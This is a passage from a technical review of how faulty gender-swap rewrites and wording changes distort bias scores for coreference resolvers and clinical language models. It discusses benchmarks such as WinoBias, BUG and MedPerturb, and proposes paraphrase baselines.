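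A rewriting program that relied on this resolver could correctly change a male surgeon into a woman, but it would leave the pronoun unchanged when changing a female surgeon into a man. The resolver's stereotype would then affect the score of the model under test.

Rudinger and colleagues built the Winogender test to measure this. It has 120 sentence templates covering 60 occupations, such as one in which a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late". The end of each sentence shows whom the pronoun refers to, whatever its gender. Each template comes with "he", "she" and "they", and with two ways of describing the other person, which makes 720 sentences. Ten people judged each sentence, and 94.9% of their answers matched the intended reading.

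The Stanford resolver resolved the two sentences differently in 68% of the pairs that differed only in "he" or "she". A statistical resolver did so in 28% of pairs and a neural one in 13%. These percentages are flip rates, with the resolver as the tested model. All three resolvers linked male pronouns to the occupation more often than female pronouns. None of them ever linked a female pronoun to "the manager", although women were 38.5% of American managers at the time.

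Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) published a similar test, WinoBias, at the same time in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. It has 3,160 sentences, each mentioning people in two of 40 occupations. In half the sentences, the correct link matches the stereotype according to US labour statistics, such as a female nurse, and in the other half it contradicts the stereotype.

Some of the sentences require an understanding of the situation, as in "The lawyer called the secretary because she needed legal advice for a client" (an invented example). In others, grammar is enough. In "The secretary called the lawyer and then thanked her", the pronoun must mean the lawyer, because a secretary who thanked the secretary would thank "herself". These are the F1 scores on the test half of the data:

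| Resolver | Understanding needed, fits stereotype | Understanding needed, against stereotype | Grammar enough, fits stereotype | Grammar enough, against stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 72.0 | 37.5 | 47.8 | 26.6 |
| Statistical | 62.9 | 58.3 | 68.5 | 57.8 |
| Neural | 74.9 | 47.7 | 88.6 | 77.3 |

The gap averages 18.3 points here. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 21.1, which matches their results on the development half. Even where grammar determined the answer, the neural resolver scored 11 points lower when that answer went against the stereotype.

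The training data was probably part of the cause. In OntoNotes, the news and conversation texts that the resolvers learned from, over 80% of the people referred to with a gendered pronoun were male. Zhao and colleagues retrained the neural resolver on the original texts and gender-swapped copies, and removed bias from its word representations. Its gaps on WinoBias fell from 27.2 and 11.3 points to 2.1 and 0.4, while its score on OntoNotes fell by only 0.7.

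### Ordinary text is less extreme

WinoBias and Winogender deliberately remove nearly every clue except the stereotype. Real letters contain names, titles and repeated pronouns, which make coreference easier to resolve. Zhao and colleagues checked this by swapping the gender of everyone in a set of OntoNotes documents. The neural resolver's F1 fell from 66.4 to 65.9 and the statistical one's from 61.3 to 60.3.

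That is only partly reassuring, because OntoNotes also scores mentions of places and objects, so a resolver could do noticeably worse on women's pronouns without lowering the total score much. The comparison is also a counterfactual test with its own rewriting errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result a lower bound on the bias. That seems backwards, since a botched swap would normally make the rewritten text harder to resolve and widen the gap.

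Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, searched real text from Wikipedia and medical papers for similar sentences. They used 14 grammatical patterns that usually link an occupation to a pronoun, such as "the officer who distinguished himself". The resulting dataset, BUG, contains 108,419 sentences. People checked a sample of 1,700 and found that the patterns had identified the person's gender correctly in 85%.

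On the checked sentences, the resolver SpanBERT did 10.2 points better with male pronouns than with female ones, and 6.0 points better when the sentence fitted a stereotype. Its accuracy also fell towards chance as the pronoun got further from the occupation. Further training on sentences that go against stereotypes roughly halved both gaps but lowered overall accuracy by one point.

BUG uses different sentences for women and men, and the ones about women may be harder. *Counter-GAP*, the test that swaps everyone in a passage, shows how much such differences can affect the measured gap. The larger version of SpanBERT did 5.3 points better on men in one set of Wikipedia passages, but 3.2 points better on women in a set of passages from fiction. When every fiction passage had a male and a female version, it did 1.9 points better on men. The other three resolvers tested on these matched passages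 also did better on men, by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

| Test | Kind of text | What the gap compares | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, understanding needed | Written for the test | With and against stereotype | 4.6 to 34.5 |
| WinoBias, grammar enough | Written for the test | With and against stereotype | 10.7 to 21.2 |
| BUG | Real, unmatched | With and against stereotype | 6.0 |
| BUG | Real, unmatched | Men and women | 10.2 |
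| *Counter-GAP* | Real, with matched versions | Men and women | 0.5 to 3.6 |
| OntoNotes, everyone swapped | Real, with matched versions | Original and swapped | 0.5 to 1.0 |

Matched versions are the fairest comparison for someone studying the resolver. But the reason for a gap doesn't matter to someone worried about faulty pairs, because the flip rate is distorted even if the program makes more mistakes on the texts about women only because they are harder.

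Even a small gap can grow over a long chain. Suppose a program handles each mention of a man correctly 99% of the time and each mention of a woman 98% of the time. If errors are independent and each text has ten mentions, it will botch about 10% of the texts about men and 18% of those about women. With *F* at 3% and *G* at 25%, the observed flip rates are 5.2% and 7.0%. A difference of one point per mention has become nearly two points in the bias score. (Errors that come in clusters would usually make the difference smaller.)

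### People whom resolvers barely recognise

The largest gaps involve people who use neither "he" nor "she". In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé (2021) collected 95 documents from Wikipedia, LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction, all by or about transgender and non-binary people, and ran five coreference resolvers on them. The best F1 score was 34% on a strict measure. One of the five resolvers scores 60% on a standard test set by the same measure.

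Many of the errors occurred before linking, because the resolvers failed to detect the pronouns. They found at least 95% of the uses of "he" and "she", and 85% to 97% of the uses of "they". They found at most 25% of newer pronouns such as "ze", and two of the resolvers found none. A rewriting program built on any of these resolvers would leave most of the newer pronouns unchanged, so nearly every swap involving them would be incomplete. A tester who compared flip rates for people called "ze" and people called "she" would therefore mostly be measuring differences in how often the rewriting failed.

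Cao and Daumé also raise a problem that affects even pairs with no faults. Writers use a name when a pronoun would be unclear. "John and Mary visited her mother" is fine, but if the names become "H. Martinez" and "R. Modi", a real writer would probably have written "Modi's mother". Similarly, in the correct rewrite about Mr. Reed, a person starting from scratch might have written "call the son" instead of "call him". So *F* itself includes some flips caused by wording that nobody would naturally use.

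### "Him" and "his" are different problems

In *WINOPRON*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found faults in Winogender. Some pairs of templates were not parallel, some contained typos, and 17% needed rewording to work with "they". The pronoun forms were also unbalanced. Of the 120 templates, 89 used a subject pronoun such as "he", 27 used a possessive such as "his", and only four used an object pronoun such as "him".

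Their corrected version has 120 templates of each type. On average, nine models, including newer resolvers and general language models, scored 10 points lower on it. This drop doesn't measure how much the old faults had inflated scores, because the new version also contains far more object pronouns, which are harder. The largest language model they tested, FLAN-T5-xxl, was right for 96.3% of subject pronouns and 90.0% of possessives, but only 78.6% of object pronouns.

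They also listed the occupations for which SpanBERT showed a bias with each pronoun form. To measure the overlap between two lists, they divided the number of occupations on both by the number on at least one, so 1 means the lists are identical. For "him" and "his", the overlap was 0.07 in the smaller version of SpanBERT and 0.22 in the larger. For the two uses of "her", it was 0.13 in the smaller version and 0.00 in the larger.

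This makes unequal errors hard to predict from a list of stereotypes. A resolver could link "his" to a male secretary but miss "him" in the next sentence, leaving the text half-swapped. People who are mostly acted on, such as patients whom a nurse examines and a doctor sends home, might also get more faulty rewrites than the people acting on them.

### What recent tests add

All these resolvers are now out of date, and testers increasingly use general language models for the rewriting. There is little evidence on how accurately current models identify people of different genders.

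In the clearest result, from Shore and colleagues' 2025 test, GPT-4o confidently chose the intended person far more often when the names and pronouns were male. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the test sentences were short and contained few clues.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) uses WinoBias, Winogender and similar sentences to test the calibration of small open models. A model is well calibrated if, when it is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. Most of the models were worse calibrated for female pronouns. If a program sends a word to a human reader only when the model is unsure, more of the confident mistakes it misses could be about women. But the result is shaky because the paper is inconsistent about Gemma-2-9B. The text reports much worse calibration for male pronouns, while a table caption reports the model's highest error for female ones. A model can also be equally accurate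 for both genders but overconfident about one, so worse calibration doesn't imply lower accuracy.

The most recent evidence covers stereotypes rather than coreference. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) measures how often ten models attribute a stereotypically feminine or masculine phrase to someone of the opposite gender. A higher index means they do so more often.

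| Model | Feminine phrases | Masculine phrases | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.275 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.115 | 0.120 | No |

Gemini readily gave feminine phrases to men but almost never gave masculine phrases to women, and Claude Sonnet did the reverse. Of all ten models, three leaned in the same direction as Gemini, two leaned in the same direction as Claude Sonnet, and five showed no significant difference. If these patterns carry over to rewriting, one model might be worse at rewriting a mechanic as a woman and another at rewriting a nurse as a man. A tester can't assume that the errors will always be in the rewrites about women, or that one rewriting model's fault rate applies to another.

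### Has anyone measured the effect itself?

It is still an inference that unequal accuracy distorts the bias score. The published results for BiasFinder, PANDA and HInter all include flips, but none separates faulty pairs by gender or occupation and calculates their effect on the score.

Two studies measured part of it. When Sharma and colleagues checked GPT-4o's rewrites, all four failures concerned the poster rather than the other party. This suggests that *e* was unequal in a real pipeline, though between roles in a conflict, not genders. They did not measure how the errors affected their results. Souani and colleagues ran their models on the copies that HInter had rejected, which is close to measuring *G*, but they did not establish which of those copies were faulty.

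The missing experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could take a few hundred automatic rewrites of texts about men and women in several occupations, correct every error by hand, and run the same model on the uncorrected and corrected versions. The difference between the two flip rates would be the distortion.

Until then, the case rests on the arithmetic, which is certain, and on the resolver tests. Some inequality in *e* is very likely for older resolvers, but in a good modern pipeline it could be anywhere from trivial to several points.

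### How this compares with real bias scores

Real flip rates are small enough for such errors to matter. Qian and colleagues measured flip rates on five language tasks with the perturber, their trained rewriting model. They tested RoBERTa and a version called FairBERTa, which they trained from scratch on text the perturber had rewritten. The table shows averages across the tasks, before and after they also fine-tuned the models on rewritten examples of each task.

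| Model and amount of training text | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 16 GB | 4.75% | 4.08% |
| RoBERTa, 160 GB | 4.66% | 3.23% |
| FairBERTa, 16 GB | 4.25% | 3.39% |
| FairBERTa, 160 GB | 3.57% | 3.19% |

All the values here lie between 3% and 5%, and fine-tuning on rewritten examples lowers the average by 0.84 points. The next table shows *e* multiplied by *G*, the number of points that faulty pairs alone would add to a flip rate.

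| Share of faulty pairs | *G* = 10% | *G* = 25% | *G* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

If 5% of the perturber's rewrites were faulty and half of those flipped, those flips would account for more than half of RoBERTa's 4.66%. Nobody has published the perturber's fault rate, but between a tenth and a quarter of the human rewrites it was trained on were incomplete or incorrect. *G* is also unknown. Many of the tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, hardly depend on who "she" is, so *G* might be close to *F* and the distortion close to zero.

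A few pairs can noticeably change the score on the smaller tasks. The eight published scores for film reviews are all multiples of 0.51%, the score that one flip in 196 pairs would give. One model's score on this task worsened from 1.02% to 3.06% after fine-tuning on rewritten examples. That would be a change from two flips to six, so four bad rewrites would be enough to explain it.

The improvement from fine-tuning is also open to doubt because the same perturber wrote both the training examples and the test. When it made a mistake in a training example, the faulty copy kept the original's label, so the model learned to give the same answer despite the mistake. Fine-tuning could therefore have lowered *G* as well as *F*, and the model would look fairer partly because it had become less sensitive to the perturber's errors. Testing the models on pairs from a different rewriter would show how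 much of the improvement was real.

### When the correct answer changes

Correct flips count the same as errors in the equation, so a perfect model has a *G* of 100% on a pair where the right answer changes.

In the expert check by Qian and colleagues, 9 of 125 labels differed from the original ones. If the correct answer had changed in all nine cases, and in the same share of every test, a perfect model would flip on 7.2% of pairs, which is worse than any average in their results. The true figure may be lower, because they attribute four of the disagreements, all on one task, to noise in the original data, where the old label may already have been wrong. The other five came from a task about whether two questions mean the same thing. They say the rewrites changed the meaning more drastically there because many of the questions were sexually explicit. Those five alone would give a perfect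 model a flip rate of 4%.

They advise particular caution with hate speech. Some definitions cover only attacks on groups with less power in society, so a hateful comment about women may no longer count as hateful when it is rewritten to be about men. A classifier that follows such a definition should then change its label.

Suppose that the right answer changes in 5% of pairs. Model A is nearly unbiased. It correctly flips its answer on 90% of those pairs and flips on only 1% of the others. Model B flips on 3% of the others, but on only 10% of the pairs where the right answer changes, because it is too crude to detect most of the changes.

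| | Flips on other pairs | Flips where the answer should change | Observed flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 90% | 5.5% |
| Model B | 3% | 10% | 3.4% |

Model A is both fairer and more accurate, and it gets the worse score.

### Clean pairs about a narrower world

A tester can lower *e* by discarding every text that might be rewritten incorrectly, as BiasFinder does with most texts about several people. But the remaining texts may no longer represent those the model will process.

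Suppose a test set has 1,000 notes, 700 that mention one person and 300 that mention several. With perfect rewrites, the model would flip on 2% of the single-person notes and 8% of the others, or 3.8% overall. If a filter removes 250 of the notes that mention several people, the flip rate on the remaining 750 is 2.4%. That score is more than a third too low, even if every remaining pair is sound.

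The tester could report the two kinds separately and weight them by how common they are, but this would bring the figure back to 3.8% only if the 50 surviving notes are typical of the 300. They are more likely to be the easiest ones, with a name in every sentence.

Filtering can remove a lot of text. *Counter-GAP* started with 2,585 passages from fiction and kept 1,002. It dropped a passage if the annotators didn't identify the same person in all four versions, if a version contradicted common sense or if a real person appeared in it. It also removed some at random to balance the numbers of men and women. These rules are reasonable for a test of coreference resolvers, where an ambiguous passage has no correct answer. They don't justify a hospital leaving ambiguous notes out of its test, because its model will have to read such notes.

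A filter can also remove more texts about one group than another. If a resolver often fails to link "she" to "the mechanic", a program that discards uncertain texts will remove many about female mechanics and keep most of those about male ones. Texts about female mechanics may already be scarce. In BUG, whose sentences come from Wikipedia and medical papers, about three-quarters of the sentences have a male pronoun, and sentences that fit a stereotype outnumber those that go against it by nearly two to one. After filtering, a tester might have too few sentences that go against a stereotype to draw conclusions about them, though bias seems most likely there.

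Publishing the number of discarded texts for each group would at least reveal the problem. It would be better to have people rewrite a random sample of the discarded texts by hand and run the model on those too. Even 100 would show whether the model's prediction changes much more often on them than on the texts that were kept.

### Do the rankings survive?

Many testers only want to know which of several models is least biased. They could argue that rewriting errors don't matter, since every model gets the same faulty pairs.

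That argument works if the models also respond to the faults in the same way. If *e* and *G* are the same for all of them, the observed rate goes up whenever *F* does, so the models are still ranked correctly. The differences between them shrink, so with 20% of pairs faulty, a true difference of 5 points looks like 4.

But *G* belongs to the model as much as to the pairs. Suppose that 4% of the pairs are faulty. One model reads closely and notices when a pronoun no longer fits, and the other mostly ignores pronouns:

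| | *F* | *G* | Observed flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close reader | 3% | 40% | 4.5% |
| Careless reader | 4% | 10% | 4.2% |

The close reader is less biased but comes second. In general, the fairer model A falls behind model B when

$$e\,(G_A - G_B) > (1-e)(F_B - F_A)$$

In this example, that happens when more than about 3.2% of the pairs are faulty. The risk is greatest when the models have similar values of *F* but differ a lot in ability, for example when a tester compares this year's best model with a small one from 2022.

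Rankings also fail when developers use different tests. If one used a word list and another used a careful hybrid program, their models' flip rates include different amounts of error. Rankings of groups or occupations can fail even within one test, because *e* can differ between them. A ranking also doesn't help an organisation with a fixed limit. If it accepts only models with a flip rate below 4%, a model with an *F* of 3% and a *G* of 25% passes when 4% of the pairs are faulty and fails when 5% are.

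Even with carefully checked pairs, the ranking of resolvers can depend on how bias is measured. *Counter-GAP* compares four resolvers on two measures. The first is the difference in accuracy between male and female versions, and BERT-large was the least biased on it, at 0.5 points. But a resolver that fails on the woman in one passage and on the man in another has a difference of zero, because the two biases cancel out. The second measure is how often a resolver's success changes when the genders are swapped, minus how often it changes when only names of the same gender are swapped. SpanBERT-large was the least biased on this measure, and BERT-large came second.

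## Telling a demographic effect from the effect of any edit

Even a perfectly rewritten counterfactual pair differs in wording as well as in the person's gender, and language models often change their answers when only the wording changes. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compared the two effects on 919 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset, all chosen because gender was not clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed a small DeepSeek-R1 model's answers on 14.9% of the questions. Rewording one sentence without changing the gender, which altered about the same share of the text, changed its answers on 14.1%.

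The flip rates for gender swaps and rewordings differ by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27). A tester who ran only the gender swap would report a flip rate of 14.9% and probably call the model biased. A larger DeepSeek-R1 model flipped on 7.4% of the gender swaps and 6.0% of the rewordings. That 1.4-point gap is less likely to be chance (p = 0.04), but is still much smaller than the raw flip rate.

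### Two changes in one edit

A tester can change a patient's gender in a text by turning "28F" into "28M", swapping the pronouns or adding "the patient is a man" at the start. Each edit also changes the words in the model's input, how common they are and how they divide into tokens. If the answer changes, any of these could be the reason, rather than the patient's gender.

In causal inference, the edit is called a *compound treatment* because it changes the attribute and the wording together. A tester who attributes a flip to gender assumes *treatment variation irrelevance*, meaning that every way of carrying out a treatment has the same effect. Yang and colleagues argue that language models violate this assumption. If so, the question "How does the patient's gender affect the answer?" has no single answer until someone specifies the wording.

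A tester can deal with this in three standard ways: define the treatment so narrowly that only one version exists, try several versions and show that they agree, or estimate an average effect across versions. Yang and colleagues use the third. They measure how much the model's output changes after a *baseline edit*, which rewords the text without changing its meaning or demographics, and test whether the demographic edit changes the output more. The baseline edit serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial.

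### How often answers change for no good reason

A model can give different answers to the same text. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Two runs on the same text disagreed on 8.7% of yes-or-no decisions. Across six models, this rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Taking a majority vote over five runs reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's disagreement by 39%. Making the models always choose the most likely word eliminated the disagreement in three of the four models run locally, but a model on an online service still sometimes gave different answers to the same text.

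Small edits unrelated to demographics can also flip decisions. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) changed only the punctuation or one word, such as "significant" to "substantial", and about 5% of decisions flipped. Their demographic swaps flipped only 2.2% on average across 11 models.

Whether a demographic effect looks large depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) audited models on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. Repeating the audit changed 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions, but reordering the answer options changed 38% to 73% of decisions on some small models.

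### Matching the amount of rewording

Yang and colleagues first checked whether the size of an edit matters. They gave Llama 3.1 8B paraphrases of 100 patient cases, changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens. As the share grew, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient should see a clinician. A paraphrase that changes many more tokens than the gender swap would therefore hide a real effect, and one that changes far fewer would exaggerate it.

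To match the two, they made a separate paraphrase for each text:

1. Measure the share of tokens that the demographic edit changed.
2. Ask GPT-5.2 to reword the original without changing its meaning, altering the same share.
3. Measure the result and ask again, up to 50 times, until the two shares are within half a percentage point.
4. If no attempt gets that close, keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.

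In one post, a 28-year-old woman asks why her arms hurt when she sneezes. The gender swap changes one token out of 58, so the paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of how intense the ache is. Of the 200 paraphrases made to match gender edits in these cases, 196 met the target.

A simpler baseline adds the same sentence to the start of every text. For the patient cases, Yang and colleagues used "A family member came with me to the appointment." This sentence, which they call irrelevant, suggests that the patient has support and is already seeing a doctor, and both could affect whether the patient should manage at home. It also adds the same number of words to every text, regardless of how many words the swap changed. Yang and colleagues treat the paraphrase as the main comparison, which seems right.

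### Shifts too small to flip an answer

The flip rate misses a model that becomes less sure of an answer without changing it. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities that the model gives each answer, using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

*P*(*k*) and *Q*(*k*) are the probabilities of answer *k* before and after the edit, and *M*(*k*) is their average. The result is 0 if the edit leaves every probability unchanged and 1 if it moves all the probability from one answer to another.

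Suppose the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, so *M* is 90% for "yes" and 10% for "no". The first sum is 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.10), or 0.024. The second is 0.018, and their average is 0.021.

| Probability of "yes" | Does the answer flip? | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 95% → 85% | No | 0.021 |
| 55% → 45% | Yes | 0.007 |

The first shift has the larger divergence, although only the second counts towards the flip rate.

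Each text now has two divergences, one for the gender swap and one for the matched paraphrase. The test subtracts the second from the first and asks whether the average difference is above zero:

$$\Delta_i = \text{JSD}_i(\text{swap}) - \text{JSD}_i(\text{paraphrase}), \qquad t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of texts. A large positive *t* means that the swap changes the model's output more than the paraphrase does. The test compares the two edits within each text, so it doesn't matter if some texts are more unstable than others.

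In simulations, this test detected moderate effects that a comparison of flip rates almost always missed. It requires the model's probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. A tester can estimate them by asking each question many times and counting the answers.

### MedPerturb with a baseline

Yang and colleagues used this method to recheck a result from *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which compared four language models with 36 medical students on three yes-or-no questions: whether a patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. The part about gender and tone used 50 invented cancer cases and 50 Reddit posts.

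Llama 3 8B made the gender swaps from a one-line prompt, "Please swap the gender in the following text, making no other changes." In the worked example, a 58-year-old woman with cancer writes that she nearly fainted but her husband caught her. The rewrite changes "female" to "male" in two places and "husband" to "wife", so the swap covers the whole text.

Llama apparently made other changes too. The researchers report that the cancer cases averaged 5.92 sentences before the gender swap and 5.68 after it, a net loss of 12 sentences across the 50 cases. Swapping gender shouldn't remove any sentences, so Llama must have altered some punctuation or layout.

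Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and tone influence the models more than they influence people. Their measure was *mutual information*, which is higher when the answers to the original texts make the answers to the edited texts easier to predict. It is a poor measure for comparing models with people because it also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that answers "yes" in 99 of 100 cases and never changes an answer scores 0.08 bits, while a person who answers "yes" in half the cases and changes a tenth of the "yes" answers and a tenth of the "no" answers scores 0.53. On some questions the models gave nearly every case the same answer, so they could have scored lower than people without being less stable.

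Results in an appendix to the same paper also suggest the problem that Yang and colleagues later raised. The prompt told the models that they were physicians, and changing "physician" to "oncologist" altered between 2% and 16% of the answers on the cancer cases, depending on the model and question, even with random sampling turned off.

Yang and colleagues repeated the gender and tone tests on two Llama 3.1 models and added matched paraphrases. Their 120 tests covered four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and the two models. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, and all five involved rewriting the patient's message in an excitable tone. None of the 60 tests on swapping or removing gender was significant.

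This is weaker evidence than 120 tests might suggest. They all use the same 100 cases, and the smaller model classified 99 of those patients as needing a test or referral. With answers that uniform, some of the measures could hardly have detected an effect of any size.

The researchers checked that the method can detect a large effect. When they asked "Is this patient male?", the gender swap changed the answer in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more than the paraphrase did. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect beyond that of the paraphrase.

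They also compared each edit's effect with the models' ordinary variation between runs. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed an effect larger than that variation, but only two of those effects were also larger than the paraphrase's. With the larger model, the gender swap's effect on two questions was larger than the variation between runs but not larger than the paraphrase's. A tester who had only rerun the original texts would have reported a gender effect on those two questions.

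### What MedPerturb's authors did next

Gourabathina and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Four of them returned to the subject in *Sense and Sensitivity*, which doesn't cite Yang and colleagues and compares the models with physicians instead of a paraphrase baseline. On cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after an edit, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 points on average, while the models' accuracy fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points.

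The study presents this as a test of whether models change their recommendations when physicians do not. This is worth testing because a hospital needs a model that ignores irrelevant details, whatever the reason for its mistakes. But the comparison doesn't show whether the model reacted to gender or to the new wording. The physicians' unchanged recommendations suggest that the edit preserved the medical content, but physicians may also be better than models at ignoring wording.

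The results for one model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, look more like a reaction to wording. These are its accuracies on whether the patient should see a clinician:

| Version of the case | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 82.8% |
| Gender swapped | 59.6% |
| Gender removed | 59.5% |
| More expressive tone | 61.8% |
| More uncertain tone | 59.0% |

Swapping a patient's gender and removing it are quite different demographic changes, yet they lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, as did changing the tone. The tone results cover only some of the cases, so they aren't strictly comparable with the gender results. Running the model on GPT-4o paraphrases that keep the patient's gender would show whether rewriting alone lowers accuracy.

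### Professors and nurses

The same framework found a clear gender bias in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, balanced by gender and occupation, and asked two Qwen3 models which job each person had. They expected that changing a man to a woman would make "professor" less likely, so they used a *signed regression*, which measures direction as well as size:

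$$y_i(\text{swap}) - y_i(\text{baseline}) = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The score *y* is the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse", *dᵢ* is +1 for a swap to a woman and −1 for a swap to a man, and *εᵢ* is whatever the swap direction doesn't explain. A negative *β* means the model is less likely to answer "professor" rather than "nurse" for a woman.

For both models, *β* was about −0.5. If a model gave the two jobs equal probability for a man, it would give "professor" a probability of about 38% for the same biography about a woman. But for most biographies the models gave one job a probability close to 100%, so few answers changed. In the larger model, the gender swap flipped 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the difference between the two flip rates was no longer significant for the smaller model, but the regression still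 showed a clear effect.

Swapping in both directions has another advantage. Suppose any edit at all lowers the "professor" score by 0.2, and changing the gender moves it by 0.5. Turning a man into a woman changes the score by −0.7, and turning a woman into a man changes it by +0.3. Multiplying each by its *d* and averaging gives:

$$\beta = \frac{(+1)(-0.7) + (-1)(+0.3)}{2} = -0.5$$

The effect of editing cancels out, which may be why *β* in the larger model was nearly the same with the paraphrase as the baseline (−0.485) as with the fixed sentence (−0.488). It cancels only if editing has the same effect in both directions. If a program made more mistakes with "her" than with "his", some of the effect would remain.

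### Race and pain treatment

*Q-Pain* (2021) tests whether models recommend pain medication equally for patients of different races and genders. It avoids coreference errors by using templates. The version printed in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (2024) has slots for race, gender and pronouns, and a program fills every pronoun slot at once. The example mentions only one person, "Patient D".

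Yang and colleagues repeated the original experiment with GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. Five of 28 comparisons between groups, such as Black men and Asian women, showed a significant difference, compared with seven in the original study. In three of the five, the model gave a higher probability of refusing treatment to Asian men. Paraphrasing the text also produced a significant change in four of the five, which the researchers take as a reason to doubt that race caused the differences.

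That argument is weaker than the others in the paper. Two effects can both be significant and still differ greatly in size, so the demographic effect has to be compared directly with the effect of the paraphrase. The researchers did this in a second experiment, which tested whether Black or Asian men fared worse than white men in GPT-2 and two Qwen3 models. They did not find this in any of the six comparisons with the matched paraphrase.

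These swaps went only from white to another race, so the effect of editing could not cancel out, and the choice of baseline mattered more. For Asian men in GPT-2, *β* was a highly significant −0.087 against the fixed sentence but only −0.004 against the paraphrase.

### Long chains need bigger baselines

The number of words in a swap depends largely on how often the text refers to the person. In the sneezing post, the swap changes one token out of 58. In the triage note about Mrs. Carter, it changes five words out of 35, or 14%. If a tester used a one-word paraphrase as the baseline for both, the model might seem more sensitive to gender in the note just because the swap changed more of it. A matched paraphrase of the note should also change five words:

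> Mrs. Denise Carter, 62, is a Black former nurse with chest pain. Her spouse brought her here. White cell count is normal. Her daughter is a physician, and she requests a call about the results.

The swap and the paraphrase now make the same number of changes, but the swap alters words that all refer to one person, while the paraphrase alters unrelated words. The changes can also fall in different places. On MedQA, Yang and colleagues reworded a single sentence, whereas a person's pronouns may be spread through the whole text. A tester could at least reword the same sentences that the swap changes. For names, a tester can get a closer match by substituting another name of the same gender, as the name-only variant in EQUITRIAGE did. This doesn't work for pronouns because English has no other pronoun equivalent to "she".

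A good paraphrase doesn't change whom the words refer to, so it also can't reproduce a half-swapped chain like the one in the Mrs. Reed text. This means that comparing the swap with a paraphrase doesn't remove the flips caused by rewriting errors. In the earlier example, faulty pairs raised the flip rate from 3% to 3.9%. If the model also flipped on 3% of paraphrases, the extra 0.9 points would look like an effect of gender.

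A deliberately incomplete swap could measure this problem. This is a proposal, and no published test seems to have tried it. The tester would take texts with a correct, hand-checked swap and run the model on four versions of each:

| Version | Example | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Mrs. Reed told the nurse that her son would drive her home. | 0 |
| Matched paraphrase | Mrs. Reed informed the nurse that her son would take her back. | 3 |
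| Full swap | Mr. Reed told the nurse that his son would drive him home. | 3 |
| Incomplete swap | Mr. Reed told the nurse that her son would drive her home. | 1 |

If the incomplete swaps flip far more answers than the full ones, even a small share of faulty pairs could distort the score. The number of changed words couldn't explain the difference, because the incomplete swaps change fewer words. If the two rates are about the same, these errors probably matter little for that model and task. If the incomplete swaps flip fewer answers, the result is harder to interpret, because the model's answers might depend on the unchanged pronouns, or the smaller edit might just have less effect.

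The planted errors should resemble those that human readers found in the real pairs, and they should appear in similar texts. If a program confuses two sisters, for example, leaving one pronoun unchanged in a note about a single patient would be a poor way to estimate the effect of that error.

### Can a biased model pass?

A model can change its answers equally often after gender swaps and paraphrases and still be biased. Suppose each kind of edit changes 10 answers out of 100. The paraphrases lead the model to recommend more urgent care for five patients and less urgent care for five, but in nine of the ten answers changed by gender swaps, the woman gets less urgent care than the man. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

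This is a serious objection to one of Yang and colleagues' own results. They reanalysed DiscrimEval, which asks models to make decisions about people described by age, race and gender. Changing the person described from white to Black raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. But none of the 14 demographic changes they tried had a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase.

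Yang and colleagues' tests on DiscrimEval ignored the direction in which answers changed. Paraphrases that push some answers up and others down by similar amounts can therefore match the size of a racial effect that consistently pushes answers one way. Yang and colleagues say their signed regression doesn't apply as directly here, because every comparison uses the same reference person. A tester could still check whether the signed difference between the demographic version and the paraphrase averages zero. Without that check, the result doesn't rule out a consistent racial effect.

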